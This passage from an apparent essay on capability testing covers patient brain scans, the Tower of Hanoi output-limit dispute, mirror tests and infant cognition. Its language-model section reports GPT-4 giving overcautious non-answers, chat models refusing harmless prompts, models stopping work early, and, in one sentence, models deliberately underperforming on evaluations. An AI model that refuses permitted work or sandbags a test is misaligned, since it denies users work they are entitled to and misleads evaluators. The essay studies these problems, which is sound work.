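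Bodien and colleagues took several precautions against false positives. Software analysed the recordings, with statistical corrections for the number of comparisons, and fMRI responses had to appear in brain regions chosen in advance. The staff who examined patients at the bedside did not know the scan results. The tasks also lasted for minutes, so a brief burst of activity would not count. However, the study kept each patient's best result from the first day of testing, which makes false positives more likely. If each method wrongly detected a response in 5 per cent of patients, and everyone had both tests, about 24 of the 241 would appear to respond by chance, which is a lot but well below the 60 in whom the study detected a response.

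The centres also tested their methods on healthy volunteers, in groups of 5 to 16, and detected between 70 and 100 per cent of them. A healthy volunteer is a positive control, a subject known to have the capability, whose results show whether the test can detect it. The 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside are a more telling comparison. The scans detected only 43 of them, or 38 per cent. The other 62 per cent could also follow a command, so a negative scan is only weak evidence that a patient does not understand.

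Healthy volunteers are a poor guide to how patients will perform on these tests. In a smaller study, *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, imagining tennis produced a detectable brain response in nine of ten healthy people but in none of the three patients who followed commands at the bedside. It also produced one in two of the seven patients who did not follow commands. The study counted those two as false positives because it used the bedside examination as the standard, though a patient who understands but cannot move would produce the same result.

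The scans may miss so many people because imagining tennis for minutes takes more memory and persistence than squeezing a hand once, and because badly injured patients drift in and out of awareness. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance, at 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using both tests is worthwhile, since failing one does little to predict the result of the other. But the low agreement is also troubling, because if both tests measured the same capability well, patients who passed one should have passed the other more often.

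### The Tower of Hanoi

The software that runs a language model limits how many tokens the model can write. If the shortest acceptable answer exceeds that limit, the model cannot produce it, even if it has the capability being tested. In 2025, this possibility became central to a public dispute about whether language models can reason.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the experimenters could make larger step by step. The most discussed is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver must bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of n disks, one must first move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. Then one moves the largest disk, and then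 the n − 1 disks again, on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, while the method stays the same.

The models had to write out every move as three numbers, for the disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to. A program replayed the list and rejected the whole answer if one move broke a rule or the disks ended up in the wrong place, but it accepted solutions that were longer than necessary. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model for each number of disks and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks when it could reason first. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven and eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with eight disks but none with nine. Around the point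 of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although the puzzles were getting longer. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

The first objection was that the answers were too long for the system to output. Their length depends on how many tokens each move takes. The earliest criticism was based on an assumed five tokens per move, but a later check with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, gave ten.

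| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 155 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 327,670 |

The objection is right for 15 disks. Even at five tokens a move, the list needs about 164,000 tokens, more than twice the budget, so no model could have passed. At ten tokens a move, the list exceeds the budget from 13 disks on. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 disks. But the collapse came at about eight disks, where the list takes up 4 per cent of the budget at that rate. The prompt also told models to include the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, which uses more tokens, but the budget had room for about 25 copies of the eight-disk list.

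### Lawsen's comment

The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, with most of the writing. Its first version had an argument that would have saved the objection. It supposed that a model must write out the whole list of moves so far after every move. Then it writes one move, then two, then three, up to M, and at ten tokens a move the total is

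10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5 × M × (M + 1), or about 5 × (2ⁿ)².

By this formula six disks need about 20,000 tokens and seven need about 81,000, so a budget of 64,000 runs out just where the models began to fail. The match is striking, but the models did not do what the formula describes. As other readers pointed out, they went straight to the final list in long puzzles, and the length of a single list grows only in proportion to the number of moves. (The first version also claimed to be using five tokens a move when its formula used ten.)

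The revised version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) moves the formula to an appendix and accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, perhaps because they misjudge how much they may write. He cites a replication posted on Twitter in which a model stopped, saying that the pattern continued and that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long. This is a different claim, about answers that the model could give but doesn't. It may be true of some answers, but a model that stops early leaves a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 out of 1,023. They also discarded responses that did not follow the required format, which should have removed some of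 the abbreviated ones.

A longer list of moves also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will finish 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles, 28 per cent of seven-disk puzzles, 8 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. A small, steady error rate can therefore produce a steep fall in the score without any threshold at which reasoning breaks down.

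Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that a long answer may well include an unlucky pick because the software does not always choose the likeliest token. They ran DeepSeek-R1 again so that it always wrote its likeliest token, and it collapsed one disk earlier than before. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but the model could still slip, since its likeliest token can be wrong. The errors also came at different points, which is better evidence against a steady slip rate. Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks after getting through more than 100 moves with ten. Claude's near-perfect score with five disks is also better than a 1 per cent slip rate would produce. The number of moves probably explains a good part of the collapse, but not all of it.

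A model that makes a mistake on move 45 of the Tower of Hanoi may still know how to solve the puzzle. A person who understands it perfectly might well make the same kind of mistake while copying out 255 moves by hand. The failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the solution, because the test also demands accuracy over hundreds of moves. That accuracy is, however, what a test should measure if its purpose is to find out whether the model can carry out a long procedure without supervision.

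### A program instead of moves

To avoid making models write out every move, Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical sample.

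This shows that an answer can exist in another format where the first format makes one impossible, but it is doubtful that the other format tests the same capability. The program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues refuse to allow programs for this reason, and compare the request to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. When they put the solution method into the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks, so the models evidently did not fail because they lacked the method. Lawsen's test measures whether a model has the method, while the original measures whether it can carry the method out, and a model can pass the first and fail the second.

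Shojaee and colleagues repeated this check on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces must change places. Supplying a method did not help either, but this method involves trying every legal move and backing up when stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so this second result is weaker evidence that models cannot follow instructions.

A fairer test would ask for a program that solves a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, so that no model could have memorised the code. To write a correct program, a model would have to work out the method, but it would not have to write out thousands of moves.

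### Shorter answers, same failure

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) still asked for the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but split them across several answers. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and then started a new request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials for each size from three disks to ten. No single answer came close to an output limit, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and struggled with as few as four disks. They seldom made an illegal move but went back and forth without making progress.

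This is a good, though not perfectly clean, test of the obstacle that critics had named, and that obstacle did not explain the collapse. One bad move still ruined the attempt, so errors could accumulate across requests as they do within one long answer. A model that sees only a half-finished position also has to work out the next move from there, which someone following the standard method from the start does not need to do. With ten trials and one model, the exact point of failure is uncertain. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not establish where later models would fail.

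### Puzzles with no answer

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, was much stronger. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat that holds a limited number of people, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved only for five pairs or fewer. Shojaee and colleagues originally tested six or more pairs with a boat of that size and counted every answer as a failure. Even a model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have failed, so these failures provide no evidence about the models.

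In the current version, Shojaee and colleagues drop these items. They explain that with six or more pairs, the puzzle needs a boat that holds four and is less suitable for testing planning. They argue that their finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs. The three-pair solution takes only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong at the fourth. The argument seems at least partly right, since 11 crossings fit within any token budget and few models would lose their place so early in a short list. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

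When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, it had little trouble with small puzzles with a boat for two, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat, so no actor ever leaves their agent. The model did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist and none is so simple. The 100-pair result is still relevant to the dispute about length, because it shows that this model could write nearly 200 steps in the required form without a mistake when each step was easy to find.

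### Counting answers that were cut off

This dispute would have been shorter if the scores had distinguished move lists that were cut off by the output limit from those that contained a wrong move. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, make this distinction for ordinary benchmark questions. Before judging whether an answer is correct, they record whether the model stopped by itself or hit the token limit, and whether it had given a final answer by then. Their prompts ask for the answer on the last line, after the working, so a model that runs out of tokens usually gives no answer at all.

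One study tested three models from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek on 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions. The Qwen models reached the 2,048-token limit before answering in 49 of 450 attempts at the mathematics problems, and the DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. No model reached it in the 750 attempts at the science questions. An accuracy score alone would count all 54 unfinished answers as wrong, lowering the Qwen models' mathematics score by up to 11 percentage points compared with what they might have achieved with a higher limit. The limit cut off the Qwen models much more often than the DeepSeek models, so even a comparison under identical conditions can partly measure how wordy the models are.

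Yang and Hou then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, which finished all five of their previously unfinished mathematics answers. Three were correct and two were wrong, according to the automatic scoring. Five answers is a very small sample, and Yang and Hou did not run the Qwen models on mathematics at the higher limit, so nobody knows how many of the 49 would have been correct.

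## Answers the system could give but does not: motivation, caution and refusal

Some subjects fail a test although nothing visible prevents them from answering. They may have no interest in the task, hesitate to commit to an answer or, in the case of a language model, have learned to decline certain requests. Their failure to answer looks the same as inability. Animal researchers have argued about this problem most over the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own face.

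### Gallup's mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup reported the test in 1970. He gave wild-born young chimpanzees a full-length mirror for ten days, each kept alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room. At first they bobbed, called and threatened as if they had met another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror on themselves, grooming places they could not otherwise see and picking food from between their teeth. According to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*, this convinced Gallup that they recognized themselves, but he doubted his descriptions would convince anyone else.

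He therefore added a stricter test, described in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear, where the animal could see it only by reflection. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure that he could neither feel nor smell it. After the chimpanzees recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. They touched the marks over 25 times as often with the mirror. Some also inspected and sniffed the fingers they had used, although the dye had long since dried.

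The count without the mirror shows that the chimpanzees were not just feeling the dye or happening to scratch there. Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and behaved as if they were facing a stranger, so seeing a red mark on a chimpanzee's face was not enough to make an animal touch its own face.

Monkeys failed the mirror test. Gallup tested three kinds of macaque after up to 21 days with a mirror, and later gave another macaque more than 2,400 hours with one over five months. Other researchers tried to teach a baboon to recognise itself, using raisins as a reward, and gave up. Yet monkeys that see food or a person in a mirror can learn to turn round towards the real thing. They can evidently see and use reflections, which makes their failure more informative, but this ability does not show whether a monkey cares about a spot of dye.

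### Looking, caring and touching

An animal could recognise itself in a mirror and still leave a mark on its face alone. Gallup expected the chimpanzees to do what he would have done. If he saw marks on his face in a mirror, he told Nautilus, "I'd reach up and inspect those marks". Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, count motivation and attention, along with suitable senses and motor skills, among the preconditions for a valid comparison of species. In the mirror test, the animal has to look at its reflection long enough to notice the mark, take an interest in it, and be able to touch it. Gallup thought porpoises might recognise themselves but did not know how to test an animal with flippers instead of arms and fingers.

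Even among great apes, fewer than half of the animals in most studies give convincing evidence of recognising themselves. In *Small Mirrors Do the Trick*, Kopp, Ebel and colleagues (2021) tested whether the type of mirror was part of the reason. They gave 47 zoo chimpanzees two one-hour sessions with a large fixed mirror and then two with hand mirrors, one for each animal. They recorded whether the chimpanzees, which were not marked, used a mirror to explore their own bodies, usually the face and mouth. Eleven did so with the large mirror and 17 with a small one. Eight did so with both, which makes 20 in total, and nine of the 20 did so only with a small mirror.

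The space in front of the large mirror was empty 73 per cent of the time, so the chimpanzees had plenty of opportunity to use it. They seem to have found it less interesting than the hand mirrors. The median animal spent about 40 seconds on it in two hours, compared with eight minutes on the hand mirrors. Seven males and two females also threatened or hit the large mirror, while none attacked a small one. Every group had the large mirror first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Kopp and colleagues think novelty mattered more, because interest fell from the first session to the second with each kind of mirror.

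Even 20 is probably too low. Of the 17 chimpanzees that explored themselves with a small mirror, eight also did so with the large one. If the same share of all capable chimpanzees did so with the large mirror, about 23 were capable. A chimpanzee that ignores one mirror is probably more likely to ignore the other, which would make the true number higher still.

Some monkeys may not look at the mirror properly, because a direct stare is a threat among macaques. In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, monkeys with head implants for recording brain activity used the mirror to examine the implants and parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see. The researchers suggested that the conspicuous implants had overcome the monkeys' dislike of eye contact or their lack of interest. But an implant is a poor substitute for dye, because a monkey can feel the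 implant and has had time to get used to it.

An animal can also become interested in the mark by accident. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, a review of gorilla studies, describes a gorilla that discovered its mark when paint from its face came off on a water bottle. The gorilla used the mirror to touch the mark in the real trials but made no such movements in sham trials.

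Researchers have also tried to make the mark more attractive. In an experiment described in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, they marked marmosets with chocolate paste instead of odourless dye, but the marmosets still did not use the mirror to explore the mark. Indifference to the mark therefore does not seem to explain the failure, at least for marmosets.

Boredom is easier to detect when the test includes something the animal has already shown it can do. Schubiger and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which marmosets did a very easy version of the task, with no delay, both before and after the harder versions. They did worse the second time, which suggests they were no longer trying as hard. But poor motivation does not always affect the result. In several other tests with marmosets and squirrel monkeys, leaving out the animals that needed extra testing time made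 no difference to average performance.

### Children who leave the mark alone

Most Western children pass the mirror test by the age of two. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only two of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years passed. The researchers suggested that children brought up to be obedient may assume that an adult put the test mark on them for a reason, and leave it. They did not conclude that Kenyan six-year-olds lack a sense of self, and Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests May Still Have Sense of Self* also called that explanation unlikely.

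That guess is reasonable for a six-year-old but less convincing for toddlers. In a doctoral thesis, Cebioglu (2019) tested children aged 18 to 22 months and found that 68 per cent passed in urban Canada, compared with 7 per cent in rural Vanuatu. She found that differences in motivation to touch a mark or in understanding of how mirrors work did not account for the gap. Among her social measures, the best predictor of passing was how much a mother imitated her child during play.

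A later study suggests that many of the toddlers in Vanuatu were too young to pass. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children between 17 and 36 months old. Of these, 29 per cent passed, the youngest at 24 months, and most children were passing by the end of their third year. A study that stopped at two would have found almost only failures. Children who passed were also more likely to groom themselves or look embarrassed in front of the mirror. This is evidence against obedience as the main explanation, because a child who recognised herself but politely left the mark alone could still be embarrassed. Late development cannot so easily explain why the older Kenyan children failed, though, so the same score may have different causes in the two places.

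### Monkeys that pass after training

In 2015 Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys could learn to pass the mirror test. They sat each monkey in front of a mirror and shone a skin-irritating laser on its face, so that the monkey touched the spot while seeing the light in the mirror. After two to five weeks, the monkeys also touched spots of harmless light and odourless dye. Five of the seven trained monkeys went on to use the mirror to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Four monkeys that had spent time with the mirror but had not been trained did not pass the test.

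The researchers had trained the same movement that counts as a pass, so a monkey could have learned to touch its face wherever it saw a spot in the mirror without knowing that the reflection was its own. In 2017 the team addressed this criticism by training three monkeys to touch a light that they could see only in the mirror, on a board beside them. The researchers had never trained these monkeys to touch their faces, but when they shone the light there, all three touched the right place. The monkeys also passed the test with dye and used a mirror in their home cages to explore themselves.

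This is better evidence, because the monkeys had to apply what they had learned to their own bodies. The training may still have created the ability instead of revealing it. In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, a commentary on the second experiment, Liu, Liu and Huang (2017) make the familiar point that a pass proves more than a failure. But a pass proves less when it follows weeks of training in how mirror images correspond to places. The two experiments do refute the claim that rhesus monkeys could not pass even with training, which many years of failure had made plausible.

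### A fish's parasite and a dog's own smell

Other researchers have changed the test to suit the animal. The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown mark under the skin of each wrasse's throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. A wrasse can't touch its throat but can scrape it against the bottom of the tank, and three of the four fish did so. They did not scrape when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror.

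Critics, including Gallup, objected that the fish might have felt the injection or reacted to what looked like a parasite on another fish. Kohda's team ran a larger study in 2022, in which all 14 new fish scraped when they had a brown mark and a mirror. Seeing another fish with the same mark did not make them scrape. A deeper injection made fish scrape without a mirror, so critics were right that an injection can cause scraping, but the shallow injections evidently did not.

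The same study also used blue and green marks, and the fish did not scrape at those. The researchers suggest that a brown spot looks like a parasite and the other colours do not. If so, an experimenter who used only blue dye would have reported that cleaner wrasse cannot recognise themselves. Alternatively, the fish may have seen the blue and green marks less clearly. How much a pass reveals about a fish's mind is also disputed, because it may show only that the fish connects what it sees in the mirror with a place on its body.

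Dogs fail the mirror test, but they rely on smell much more than chimpanzees do. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz tested 36 dogs with an "olfactory mirror", a set of canisters holding different smells. The dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when she had added another smell to it. They might just have been interested in something new, so in a second experiment she also offered the added smell alone, and in one comparison the dogs spent longer on the mixture. Gallup and his colleague James Anderson replied that a dog may notice that a familiar smell has changed without thinking of it as its own. Their objection is sound. Horowitz's test didn't depend on vision, but it also had no equivalent of a chimpanzee seeing a mark on its eyebrow in the mirror and reaching for it, which is what made the original test convincing.

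A test can also avoid marks. Roosters warn other chickens when they see a bird of prey, but seldom when they are alone. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* reports that roosters called much less in front of a mirror than in front of another rooster, although they failed an ordinary mark test. They may have known that there was no other bird, or they may have taken the reflection for another bird that behaved too strangely to be worth warning.

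### Begging and competing

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported experiments with young chimpanzees that already begged from people by holding out a hand. The chimpanzees could beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. For example, one person had a bucket over her head while the other held a bucket beside hers, or one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. The chimpanzees begged from both about equally often, although they chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had turned her back. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that young chimpanzees probably do not understand seeing as a mental state.

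Brian Hare and colleagues suspected that begging was the wrong situation. A chimpanzee rarely depends on a helpful partner to point out or hand over food, but often competes for it. In 2000 they put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that contained two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the high-ranking animal. When the doors opened, the low-ranking chimpanzees went more often for the piece that their rival could not see. They had no such preference when the barrier was transparent, so they were not just attracted to food beside a barrier.

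In the studies that Schubiger and colleagues reviewed, chimpanzees also found hidden food more successfully when an experimenter competed for it than when the experimenter tried to help. The review also lists the distance between the pieces of food as a factor that affects such tests. This may explain why Povinelli and a colleague, who placed the food closer together, could not reproduce the food competition result in 2002. If the pieces are close, a rival who comes for one can easily take both, so it hardly matters which one the chimpanzee chooses.

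Povinelli's deeper objection was that chimpanzees might read behaviour rather than minds, and rearranging the food could not answer it. A low-ranking animal could learn to avoid food that a dominant one has faced without understanding that the dominant one sees anything. In 2001, Hare's team tried to rule this out by hiding food while a dominant rival either watched or did not. Low-ranking animals took more when the rival had not watched, or when a new rival that had not been there replaced it. Povinelli could answer that they had learned a more complex rule about who was present and facing the food when it was hidden.

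An experiment that settles this is hard to design, because a chimpanzee can only find out what another sees by looking at its body and surroundings. But the competition experiments show that chimpanzees can use a rival's line of sight to decide what to take. Someone who had seen only the begging experiments might well have concluded that they could not.

### GPT-4 and the faux pas

No one has shown that language models get hungry or bored, but their training does affect what they will say. Developers train them to follow instructions, avoid unsupported claims and decline harmful requests. This training can make a model less likely to give a correct answer even when it has worked out everything it needs.

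James Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found what looks like such a case. They compared GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on tests of understanding what others think, feel and intend. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on most of the tests but did badly on stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa visits a friend who has just put up new curtains, calls them horrible and says she hopes the friend will replace them. GPT-4 could say that the remark was inappropriate, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story did not give enough information.

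That is strictly true, because the story never says what Lisa knew. But people infer that she didn't know, and the test counts only that answer as correct. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. They concluded that it had failed earlier because it was too cautious to commit to an answer, not because it couldn't make the inference.

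The new question has only two possible answers, so a model that always said "did not know" would also get a perfect score. LLaMA2-70B, which had beaten the human participants on the original test, seems to have done something like this. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that its success reflected, at least in part, a bias towards answering that the speaker did not know. The original question had therefore ranked a biased model above people and an overcautious one, GPT-4, below them. GPT-4's caution still matters to a user who wants a straight answer about Lisa.

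These are old models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini several related tests, including false-belief tests and stories about lies, jokes and white lies. Scores were close to perfect, and GPT-5 answered and explained every one of the stories correctly. They did not include faux pas stories, so their results do not show directly whether newer models have lost GPT-4's reluctance.

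Some of the remaining errors do look like matters of judgement. In one story, a boy has spilled flour all over a kitchen when his father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini both considered the expected answer, that the father was being sarcastic, but decided that he had not noticed the mess yet, which also makes some sense. Marking their answers wrong does not distinguish them from a model that never considered sarcasm.

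### Refusing, stopping early and claiming to be unable

A refusal is the most obvious case of a model not giving an answer it might have. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested whether chat models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). With its standard instructions, a version of Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of 250 such prompts outright and partly refused another 22 per cent. Refusing the Python question would not show that the model didn't know how to stop a program, but an automatic scorer would give it the same zero as a model that had no idea.

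Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests and hardly changed their scores on ordinary tests of ability, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. So learning to refuse had not removed the models' ability to answer harmful requests.

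A refusal is not evidence that a model has an ability or that it lacks one. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon might have given a confident but nonsensical answer if it had tried. If capable and incapable models refuse equally often, a refusal is equivalent to a missing result. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, tries and fails 15, and refuses 40. Its score is 45 per cent, but it solved 75 per cent of the tasks it attempted, and it might have solved anywhere from 45 to 85 if it had attempted them all. The 75 per cent figure is a fair estimate of its ability only if the refused tasks were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful when the model refuses the most dangerous ones.

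Giving up early is harder to spot, because the model does produce an answer. It may write the first part of a program and leave a comment where the rest should go, or try one approach, meet an error and report that the task is impossible. In January 2024, OpenAI responded to many complaints about unfinished work from GPT-4 by releasing a new version intended to reduce what it called "laziness". A model may also stop because it no longer knows what to do, which testers can easily check by asking it to continue.

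A model can also be wrong about what it can do. It may reply that it cannot open a web page when its harness includes a working browser, perhaps because much of what it learned about language models describes systems without one. Its statement that it can't do something is therefore weak evidence of inability, much weaker than a serious attempt that fails. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates failures of this kind from failures that reflect a real limit. An evaluator can often tell them apart by reading the full record of a run, which shows whether the model tried to use the browser. This works less well if a model deliberately underperforms, as some may do when a low score serves their goals, because it can convincingly pretend to try.

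## Demands added by the question, and measures that avoid them

A subject that is willing to answer and able to produce the answer can still fail because the test also requires something else, such as understanding an instruction, remembering several things at once or holding back a habitual response. Psychologists call a requirement that isn't part of the capability under study an auxiliary demand. Researchers can simplify the question, or they can ask nothing and measure something the subject does anyway. Studies of infants show that this second approach can reveal a lot, but that the results are hard to interpret.

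### Hidden objects

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget played hiding games with his own three children in the 1920s and 1930s. When he covered a toy with a cloth, an infant younger than about eight months usually didn't try to get it back. He concluded that young infants do not understand that objects continue to exist out of sight. Somewhat older infants did search, but after finding a toy in one place several times, they watched him hide it in a second place and still searched in the first.

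To find a toy under a cloth, however, an infant must also work out that moving the cloth will uncover it. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tried a measure that required only looking. Infants of about five months watched a screen swing through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have touched the box. In the other event the screen completed the half circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second event, but not when the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path. Baillargeon reported similar results in 1987 for infants of four and a half months and some of three and a half.

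The full half-circle swing also involves more movement. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues showed infants the events without boring them first. The infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, so a liking for movement could produce the result. A long look therefore has more than one possible cause, although a liking for movement doesn't explain why the infants in the original experiment lost this preference when the box stood to one side.

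Other experiments still measured reaching but changed what the infant had to do. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object and then turned off the lights. The infants reached more often towards the side where the object had been. Darkness hides an object as well as a cloth does, but the infant doesn't have to remove anything. Yet planning can't be the only difficulty. Yuko Munakata and colleagues (1997) taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a toy within reach. When the toy was behind a transparent screen, the infants pulled more often than when there was no toy. When the screen was opaque, the toy made little difference. The infants knew how to pull the towel and wanted the toy, but still failed when they couldn't see it. Munakata proposed that a memory can be strong enough to affect where an infant looks but too weak to make it reach.

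Memory also affects the mistake of searching in the first hiding place. Adele Diamond tested 25 infants every two weeks and varied how long they had to wait before reaching. At seven and a half months, they made the mistake after waiting less than two seconds. By 12 months, they made it only after waiting more than ten seconds. The infants therefore had to remember the new place and resist repeating a movement that had just worked. Some looked at the right place while reaching for the wrong one.

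### Where will Maxi look?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about when children understand that someone can believe something false. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to another. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. None of the three-year-olds consistently pointed to the first cupboard, compared with 57 per cent of children between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

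Children who fail usually point to where the chocolate really is, so they do remember the story. But besides thinking about Maxi's belief, they have to interpret a question, choose a reply and hold back what they themselves know. Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Baillargeon (2016) reduced these demands for children of two and a half. In their story, somebody took the object out of the scene, so no current location competed with the right answer. The children also practised answering two simple "where" questions during the story. With both changes, they did better than chance. They failed when the practice was less useful or when the object stayed in the scene, so an experimenter who had removed only one demand might have concluded that demands were not the problem.

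Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon had already dropped the question in 2005. Infants of 15 months watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions it then moved to the other box without her seeing. When she came back and reached, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy now was than if she reached into the one where she had left it. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with films in which a man in an ape suit hid from a person in one of two haystacks. While the person was away, he left the scene. Eye tracking showed where the apes looked as the person came back to search. Of those that looked at either haystack, about two thirds looked first at the one where the person wrongly believed he was. In a second experiment, with a hidden object, about three quarters did so. (Rhesus monkeys have failed a looking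 test of false belief.)

Perner and Ted Ruffman objected in 2005 that infants might have remembered the actor, the toy and the box together and looked longer at a new combination, or might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, without having any idea of belief. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this objection with apes. The apes first tried out a new kind of barrier that looked the same from a distance but was opaque for some apes and see-through at close range for others. All then watched the same film, in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to expect the person to search in the wrong place. Because both groups saw the same film, nothing visible in it can account for the difference. The apes could still have been following a rule about what people do after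 their view is blocked, but they must have used their own experience of the barrier to apply it.

### Looking tests that other laboratories could not repeat

The more immediate problem is that the findings may not be reliable. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four well-known experiments that recorded where people looked in anticipation of someone else's action. They reproduced only one result, and it disappeared when they removed flaws in the design. Scores on the four tests should correlate if all four measure an understanding of belief, but they did not. Attempts to repeat Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment have had mixed results.

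In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds correctly anticipated where a person with a false belief would reach. The most informative of these studies is a collaboration between two laboratories that repeated this experiment in 2021. Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, showed the same films to 160 children, and only about half looked to the correct side. But about half also did so in the easy trials, in which the person's belief was true and the children just had to expect her to reach for the toy. Those trials were a check that the method worked, and the check failed. Kampis and colleagues therefore concluded that the results were not evidence for or against two-year-olds understanding belief.

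A measure with fewer demands is not necessarily better. If an experimenter records where a child looks without asking her anything, she cannot misunderstand the question, but the experimenter has to guess why she looked there.

### One grammar item, measured twice

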